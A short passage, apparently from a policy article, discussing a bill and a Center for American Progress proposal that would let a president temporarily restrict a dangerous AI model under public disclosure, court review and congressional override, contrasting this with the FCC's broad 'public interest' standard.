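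The Center for American Progress calls the bill an early attempt at the rules it wants. Those rules would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These safeguards would make it harder for officials to hide an unrelated demand, though how much harder would depend on the test the statute set. The FCC's statute sets a broad "public interest" standard, which left the agency room to obtain promises about diversity programmes and news coverage. A law that let officials hold back a model only for a specific danger, and for a fixed number of days, would leave much less room for such demands.
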